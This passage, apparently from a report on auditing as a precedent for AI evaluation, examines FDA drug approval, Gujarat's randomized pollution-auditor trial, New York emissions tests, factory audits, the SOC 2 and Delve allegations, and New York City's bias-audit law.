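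At least part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. A company that must pay for a large trial has good reason to drop weak drugs first, so its trials should succeed more often than those of a public funder that tests doubtful ideas. Comparing success rates cannot distinguish better drug selection from trials that were easier to pass. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. For harms, the estimate was so uncertain that sponsored studies could have reported either more or fewer than other studies.

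But drug selection doesn't explain everything. Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, and a company's skill at picking drugs should not affect that.

### Large heart trials before and after registration

Registering a trial means publicly stating, before its results are known, what it will measure and which outcome will count. This removes much of the freedom to choose a favorable outcome afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all 25 published later had.

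The share of trials showing a significant benefit on the primary outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) in the earlier group to 8% (2 of 25) in the later one. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Under the old rules, the researchers might have presented those measures as the main result.

This is suggestive, but the two groups of trials differed in other ways. The earlier trials relied more on surrogate outcomes, such as blood pressure or the thickness of an artery wall. By a rough sorting of the trials Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier ones relied on surrogates, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Surrogates cannot account for the whole change, though. Among the trials that measured illness or death, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

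Treatment had also improved by 2000, so a new drug had to help patients who were already doing better. A comparison of two periods can't separate this from the effect of registration. Registration probably explains some of the fall, and it takes so little effort that it is worth having even if it explains only a little. Medical trials are the main precedent for proposals to register AI tests in advance.

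Company money doesn't seem to have been the main influence on these trials. At least 23 of the 25 later ones had some company funding or donated drugs, and nearly all of them still failed to show a benefit. But the government institute was the main funder, so we can't infer much from them about trials that a company controls.

### What the power to refuse produces

The case for the present system is that most of this evidence would not exist without it. A phase 3 trial is expensive and may show that the drug doesn't work, so a company that could sell the drug without one would have little reason to run it. The 104 antidepressant trials in the two Turner studies enrolled more than 26,000 patients, and companies ran them because the FDA could refuse to approve their drugs.

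The FDA can also check the company's account of a trial, because it gets data on individual patients and can redo the analysis according to the original plan. This is why it could classify 11 trials as negative or questionable when the journals presented them as successes. Even *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, which calls the evidence for these drugs a possible "myth", accepts that the FDA's process leaves less room for distortion than journal publication. TÜV Rheinland and the rating agencies relied much more on what their clients chose to show them.

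Refusal also harms patients, who wait longer for drugs that work. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. Congress responded by changing how the agency is funded.

### User fees and deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines of six months for the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. In 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs.

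Unlike a client in the auditee-pays model, a drug company cannot choose another regulator, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it refuses the drug. The pressure on the FDA is to decide quickly. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that a missed deadline is immediately obvious and can cost an agency money, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

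In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to turn out dangerous. FDA officials said they could not reproduce the figures, and Carpenter corrected them that summer. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures showed that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

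Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors in the data matter a lot. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, and said the FDA's records had missed many too. The later study covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problems, and again found more of them among last-minute approvals. It suggested that officials short of time may neglect a drug's label and the plan for managing its risks.

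In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the data, accounted for other plausible causes and found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Such a relationship is also hard to interpret because hard cases take longer. If risky drugs raise more questions, they will tend to reach the deadline even if nobody rushes the decision. Deadlines clearly affect when the FDA decides, but whether they have made approved drugs less safe remains unsettled.

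### Aducanumab

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain deposits of a protein called amyloid. Aducanumab, which the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes some of it. Biogen tested the drug in two phase 3 trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Each enrolled about 1,650 people with early Alzheimer's and compared a low and a high dose with placebo, as *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* describes. The primary endpoint was the change in a dementia score.

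In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis of their combined data suggested that they would fail. Further data then showed that in one of them, EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo. But the low dose did not help, and in ENGAGE the high-dose group did numerically worse than the placebo group, as *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* notes.

Biogen argued that the drug worked, citing later subgroup analyses. Such an explanation can be right, but a company that searches two disappointing trials for an explanation is free to choose its analysis after seeing the results, which trial registration was supposed to prevent. The usual remedy is to test the explanation in another trial with new patients.

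Instead, the FDA and Biogen agreed in June 2019 to analyse the existing data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff investigation for the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and the company in a year. In September 2019 an FDA statistician concluded that the evidence did not meet the legal standard for effectiveness. From about October, the statisticians who had raised concerns were no longer invited to the joint working group.

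The FDA then wrote a briefing document with Biogen for the FDA's outside advisers. The agency had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. At one point it asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into Biogen's own section. The advisers met in November 2020, and none of the 11 recommended approval.

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also took an unfavourable view of aducanumab. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen that it would consider the drug for accelerated approval, which allows a company to rely on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The surrogate was amyloid, and nobody disputed that aducanumab removed it. The FDA could therefore approve the drug without settling whether it benefited patients, a question that two trials had left open. It did so on 7 June 2021 without asking its advisers about the surrogate, and three of them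 resigned.

The approval initially covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested the drug only in people at an early stage of the disease. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. It also required a trial to confirm that patients benefited, but gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete it.

It is hard to blame user fees for this, because the FDA would have kept its fee after a refusal. Hope for a treatment may have mattered more, since no drug had been shown to slow the disease and the head of the FDA's neuroscience office thought EMERGE might be "a home run". The agency's internal review found the close cooperation appropriate given the need for a treatment, but criticised the joint document because FDA staff disagreed among themselves. In a statement to ABC News, reported by Good Morning America, the FDA said it had based the approval on its scientific evaluation of the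 data. An official who badly wants a treatment to exist can come to share an applicant's view without any financial motive, and months of joint work probably make that more likely.

The approval let Biogen sell aducanumab but did not require anyone to buy it. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and had estimated that annual revenue could reach $18 billion. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to offer or cover the drug, and its revenue in 2021 was $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Unlike a bank that bought AAA securities, a hospital got no regulatory reward for buying aducanumab, so it had more reason to assess the evidence for itself.

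In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial that was supposed to justify the drug's approval, so the trial will never produce a full result. Biogen cited the time and money the trial would need and said that safety and efficacy were not the reason, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Biogen discontinues controversial Aduhelm* (2024).

Later drugs gave mixed evidence about the surrogate. Lecanemab, another amyloid antibody, slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people and received traditional approval. Roche's gantenerumab failed in two trials. The FDA's reliance on amyloid therefore had some basis, but a drug's removal of amyloid does not reliably show that it will help patients.

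### Changes to accelerated approval and FDA policy

Congress tightened accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it must set the trial's conditions by the time of approval. Companies must report progress every six months. The law also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

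These rules address the risk of waiting until 2029 for an answer. They would not have prevented the FDA from accepting amyloid as a surrogate despite its statisticians' doubts about the trials. They also make approval easier to reverse formally than in practice, since patients who believe a drug is helping them may object strongly to losing it.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters in which it had declined to approve applications, and it later said it would release new ones promptly. This makes it harder for a company to give investors and doctors a selective account of a refusal. But in June 2025 the FDA had also announced vouchers that would cut some reviews to one or two months, far shorter than the deadlines Carpenter studied.

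In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that one well-controlled trial, with supporting evidence, would replace two as the normal requirement. Before counting the supporting evidence, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck, compared with 1 in 1,600 for passing two. A single large and careful trial can be more convincing than two weak ones, so the change need not lower standards, but it makes the quality of the supporting evidence much more important. Aducanumab had one positive trial, and its second trial was the main reason to doubt that the drug worked.

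### Paid ethics boards

Before a company can test a drug on people, an ethics board must agree that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will be properly informed. In the United States, these boards are called institutional review boards. Most were once part of universities, but independent boards that charge for reviews have become more important. A company that dislikes one board's answer can try another.

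In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the system with a fictitious company. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a surgical product, a researcher and a medical licence, and sent a study plan to three independent boards. The product, Adhesiabloc, resembled a real one that had been withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*.

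Two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB, judged the product "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously after minor edits. The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the product. This was false, and the board did not check the FDA's public database, which would have shown so.

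Coast actually approved the study, which makes this stronger evidence than the fake-hip test in Europe. It shows that a careless board could stay in business. Coast had approved trials for major drug companies and advertised the speed of its reviews. However, the result doesn't mean that a third of all boards would have approved the study, because the GAO had chosen three boards with relatively light paperwork.

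The GAO also set up a fake ethics board, which had a mailbox instead of an office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The health department listed the fake board in its online directory. Three officials there handled about 600 filings a month and did not check whether the information was true.

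New rules from July 2009 required every board that reviews FDA-regulated research to register with the department. The fake board had already done so.

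## Experiments and field data on who picks and pays the auditor

Most of the evidence so far comes from failures, which don't show how the same auditors would have behaved if someone else had chosen and paid them. In 2009 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let four economists test this on working factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

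### Pollution audits in Gujarat before the trial

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The auditors had to visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

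The plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, although the court had added several safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and the average price was about 24,000. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so it is likely that many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board ignored the reports.

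### The new rules

The trial covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges did not compete with the firms they checked, because the colleges audited a different class of plant.

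In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored 0, and one whose readings averaged one standard deviation below them scored −1. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

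The averaging matters because pollution varies from day to day. An honest reading will often differ from one taken ten days later, but these differences go in both directions and mostly cancel out over many readings. They don't cancel out if an auditor habitually writes down low numbers.

### Invented readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules. The clearest results were for particulates, the fine dust from factory chimneys. Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did.

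The auditors put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% there. If plants had been spending just enough on filters to comply, the back-checks would have found the same cluster. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Many auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention, even for plants that complied.

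This made a pass almost uninformative. If 41 of 100 plants comply and auditors pass 93, then at most 44% of the passing plants comply, compared with 41% of all plants.

The new rules made the reports much more accurate. These figures, which follow from the study's regression estimates, cover eight air and water pollutants:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
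| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% in that range.

The reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. When the researchers used the back-checks to adjust for each plant's true pollution, the difference within firms was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

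### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

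The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, most of which stayed above it. This fits the way the board punished violations, since an accurate report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on it. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

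The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Which change made the difference?

The trial cannot separate the effects of its parts, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each part alone, and they expected some parts to be useless without the others. A plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if the fee is fixed. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money instead of spending it on measurements. If back-checks are the only change, auditors still have a reason to be known as lenient. Random assignment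 alone doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. The rules made a difference from the start of the first year, before auditors were paid for accuracy, so that pay cannot explain the whole effect. It probably helped, because reported pollution at these plants fell through the first year and then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the pay began. But the auditors had also just learned how the researchers scored them, which may explain some of the jump.

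Back-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after a recent back-check of one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for any reform that adopts only one part of it, such as the proposal to have an independent body assign rating agencies to new securities.

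### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, did not agree until 2015. The new guidelines required random assignment and a second check on auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the board's staff can pick them, and the plants pay a fixed price. A notice in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) shows that the board still planned to allot auditors at random for 2020–21.

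As of 2019, however, the board had not introduced the on-site back-checks, and its officials read the audit reports instead. They might notice a suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit, but they could not tell which readings were false. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

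So Gujarat adopted a different arrangement from the one the trial tested, and without back-checks the board cannot directly check whether the reports are still accurate. There are some signs that the board supervises auditors weakly. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, who audits government bodies, examined a sample of cases in which auditors had measured noise only in the daytime, and found that the board had not raised this with them. The Comptroller concluded that the High Court's orders "were not being followed prudently".

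The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar audits but had not adopted them by 2019, when plants there still certified their own compliance. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental audits across India. The rules assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

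### Competition among New York garages

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle-emissions test but lets drivers choose the garage, so it offers partial evidence on how fixed fees work when auditors aren't assigned. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010.

A garage that fails a car may earn money from the repair, but the owner can take the car elsewhere. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year if their car had failed. A loyal customer's repairs and servicing can be worth thousands of dollars a year, compared with a test fee of $11 or $27.

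Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors within 0.2 miles had higher pass rates, after accounting for make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. This effect is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so it equals roughly one in 80 failures. The first competitor seems to have had about three times this average effect. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

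The researchers did not retest any cars, so they had to infer leniency from pass rates. Higher pass rates in busy areas might instead have reflected better mechanics or cleaner cars. Two comparisons make such explanations less likely. The first uses garages that serve only their own fleet, such as a police department's, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby competitors.

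The second comparison depends on how mechanics cheat. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase them just beforehand. This also resets several indicators, which show "ready" again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from before the 2001 model year could take the test with two indicators unset, but newer cars were allowed only one, which made it harder to pass by erasing the codes. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer cars.

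Competition therefore seems to have corrupted the test mainly where cheating was easy. Regulators who can't stop customers from choosing their inspector may still be able to reduce cheating by designing a test that is harder to manipulate. New York also supervised its garages more closely than Gujarat had supervised its auditors. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks. Based on these checks and customer complaints, it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

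### Factory audits for global brands

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check that their suppliers follow rules on child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of them.

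Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. They compared different audits of the same factory, which controls for lasting differences between factories. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

Audits reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and people at the auditing company said this decision did not depend on the factory's record. The brand also generally arranged the audit either way, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of payment. The difference is not trivial, but it suggests that changing only who pays may do much less than Gujarat's whole package did.

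Who was on the audit team mattered about as much as who paid for the audit. Teams reported 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member added about 0.14 violations, while having a member with a graduate degree made no clear difference. More experienced teams reported more violations, though each extra year added less. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported 7% more. The researchers suggest that workers in these factories, most of whom are women, may speak more openly to other women.

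Unannounced audits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against surprise visits, because the study was not designed to test them and some problems, such as a locked fire exit, are much easier to hide than others, such as a missing one.

A larger problem is that nobody repeated these audits, so the researchers could not tell which reports were accurate. A well-trained team might find real dangers that others miss, or it might record trivial faults that an experienced inspector would rightly ignore. A returning auditor may have grown too friendly with the managers, or may know that they have fixed the old problems. Short and colleagues accounted for the number of earlier audits, which makes the explanation about fixed problems less likely but doesn't rule it out.

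### When nobody can repeat the measurement

Gujarat's back-checks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney and compare its number with the first. Many safety judgments can't be checked this way. It may take ten years to find out whether a AAA bond defaults, and if it does, the rating agency may have been careless or just unlucky.

A second team can still repeat an audit that depends on judgment, but honest teams will often disagree, so it takes many comparisons to grade an auditor. Suppose a careful auditor reports, on average, 80% of the faults that a second team finds, and a lenient one reports 60%. If the second team finds five faults and an auditor must have reported at least four of them to pass, the careful auditor has a 26% chance of failing and the lenient one has a 34% chance of passing. If the second team finds 100 faults and the auditor must have reported more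 than 70, the chance of misjudging either auditor falls below 2%. The board could collect many readings from each pollution auditor within a year, but aircraft types and the most capable AI models come out only a few at a time.

Two teams may also agree because they share a mistaken belief, as the rating agencies did about house prices.

Another possibility is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor notices. The fake hip and the fictitious surgical product were one-off tests of this kind. The person running the test knows the right answer, so they don't need a second opinion. However, the test only measures how well auditors find faults that somebody has thought of and can plant safely.

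Random assignment and pooled payment are easier to copy than back-checks because they don't require a true value that can be measured. On their own, they give an auditor little reason to work hard, which was also the weakness of the assignment proposal for rating agencies. Both methods also require enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they offered to audit more plants than the new rules covered.

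Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, because in more complicated fields a new auditor may need months to understand the client. Longer assignments would also give auditors time to grow close to the company's managers, which may be why returning auditors in the factory study reported fewer violations.

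## Security reports and hiring-tool audits that vendors need to sell

Companies that sell business software need a SOC 2 report mainly because their customers ask for it, whereas Gujarat's factories needed an audit because a court had ordered one. No law requires the report, but for many start-ups it works as a release certificate. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the compliance company Scytale ran billboards during New York's Tech Week in June 2026 that read "your prospect just asked for SOC 2, and you don't have it".

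### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report is an accountant's opinion on how a company protects the data it handles for customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and only an accounting firm can sign the report. The accountant examines the company's controls, which are the measures it uses to prevent or catch problems, such as requiring a second engineer to approve each software change.

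The company being audited makes most of the decisions about scope. It chooses which system to include, describes that system and lists its own controls. It also chooses which of five categories the report will cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor can object that the controls don't meet the criteria, but the company can still get a clean report on one product while nobody examines another.

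A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period of months, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked during that time.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on the nonprofit, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In December 2025 the auditor concluded that METR's security controls had been suitably designed as of 1 August. The examination excluded the Amazon servers that host METR's system and the sandboxes where its developers work. The opinion also depends on the controls having operated effectively, which the auditor did not test. These limits are normal and the report states them openly, but a customer who records only that METR "has SOC 2" will miss them.

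A customer can learn much more from a Type 2 report. Suppose a company must cut off departing employees' access within a day. Over six months 40 people leave, and the company forgets four of them. A Type 1 auditor checks only that the procedure is suitable. A Type 2 auditor who examines ten of the 40 departures at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four failures. The auditor would list any failure found as an exception in the report, and the customer could ask what went wrong.

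### The allegations against Delve

Dozens of companies now sell software that helps clients prepare for these audits, and it can save a lot of work by collecting evidence directly from the clients' systems. But in February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reported that some vendors were promising results within weeks or even hours. Some had built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to sign the reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said any five such reports would be "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman also sells SOC 2 audits, so O'Brien was also criticising competitors.

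The following month, an anonymous author made much more serious allegations about one vendor, Delve. The start-up had raised $32 million in July 2025 and promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days. Writing as an employee of a Delve client, DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company gave its clients fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that cooperative audit firms signed those conclusions without real checks.

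Much of the evidence comes from a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to its clients' draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked files, and 493 of them contained the same distinctive sentence about security software. Some drafts contained test results and the auditor's final opinion before the client had supplied a description of its company.

Shared wording is weak evidence, because many start-ups use the same cloud services and auditors often work from templates. The identical results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports said the auditor could not test certain controls because the client had no security incidents, no significant changes in key personnel and no departing customers. If each company had just a 5% chance of a significant personnel change during the period, the chance that none of the 259 had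 one would be about 1 in 590,000. But these were drafts, and auditors may still have tested controls before signing the final versions.

DeepDelver also describes being offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would have paid for the test at only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company got an automated scan instead. Pollution audits in Gujarat had also sold for less than an honest audit cost.

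Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and assured clients that their reports were valid. Delve described itself as a software platform that connects customers with independent auditors, and compared its role to that of tax preparation software. "We have never signed an audit report," it said, according to Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. In April the company said an internal investigation had found evidence of a breach by a malicious actor posing as a customer, which might explain how documents got out but not why their results matched.

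DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients went to one of two audit firms. One of the firms, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. If DeepDelver is right, both firms had a strong reason to please Delve, because they could lose hundreds of clients by annoying it but would risk only a small fee by failing one start-up.

### Why buyers did not notice

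A buyer usually sees one report from each vendor. A single report that mentions no change in key personnel over three months looks ordinary, and the pattern becomes suspicious only when it appears in many reports. SOC 2 reports are confidential and meant for customers, business partners and a few others, so few outsiders could have compared hundreds of them before the leak.

DeepDelver writes that quite a few large buyers never looked at the security report and just ticked an internal box. One would expect this if a purchasing department needs the report to approve a contract but will not itself bear the cost of a data breach.

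Other, more careful buyers asked the author's company for its penetration test and latest risk assessment, and it lost several deals because it could not give satisfactory answers. These buyers had no particular reason to warn anyone else, and the company had a good reason to stay silent. DeepDelver admits that the company sent customers false answers about its security to win their business.

Buyers may have to read security reports more carefully if they can be held liable for trusting a bad one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to interpret SOC 2 reports, not just collect them.

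### What the profession and customers did next

The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it in early April. Inc. reported that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x were moving to rival platforms, but according to Infinity Compliance, Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. Both accounts could be true if Lovable had already left.

The accounting profession responded through peer review, in which accountants inspect another firm's work. SOC 2 audits were already among the engagements that a reviewer must include. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026 that addresses the same problem without naming Delve. According to the guidance, reading one audit file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, the reviewer may pick about five audits and compare them. If the risk assessments,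 sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer may conclude that the work broke professional standards. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers before inspections of firms that do SOC 2 work.

This would be a good way to catch copied reports, but it is much weaker than a back-check because the reviewer inspects the auditor's files and does not retest the client's systems. An auditor that invented different results for each client might pass. The auditor also normally hires its own reviewer, so the review has the same auditee-pays model as the original audit.

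The AICPA has also published ethics guidance on accountants' business arrangements with tool vendors and proposed new SOC 2 criteria. The public can comment on them until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). None of these steps settles whether the allegations against Delve are true.

### New York City's bias audits

SOC 2 spread without a legal requirement, but a New York City law created demand for audits of hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that score or rank job candidates. An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

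The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool screens 500 men and 500 women and selects 250 of the men and 200 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

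A long-standing federal guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can meet the law's audit requirement with a ratio of 0.5, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The required audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and a tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1 for every group. The relevant ratios exclude applicants who don't state their sex or race.

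Auditors may also pool data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Combined | 250 of 500 | 230 of 500 | 0.92 |

Under the city's rules, Employer A can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data. It can then post a ratio of 0.92, even though the tool selected women at only 60% of the rate for men among its own applicants.

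Few employers seem to have posted anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly, so an employer that treats a score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

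In nearly all the audits the researchers found, the ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure. But an employer with a bad result also had a reason not to publish it, since a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely by responding to complaints. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints in the two years to July 2025. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it. Those who want to complain may struggle, because three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about such tools went to the wrong place.

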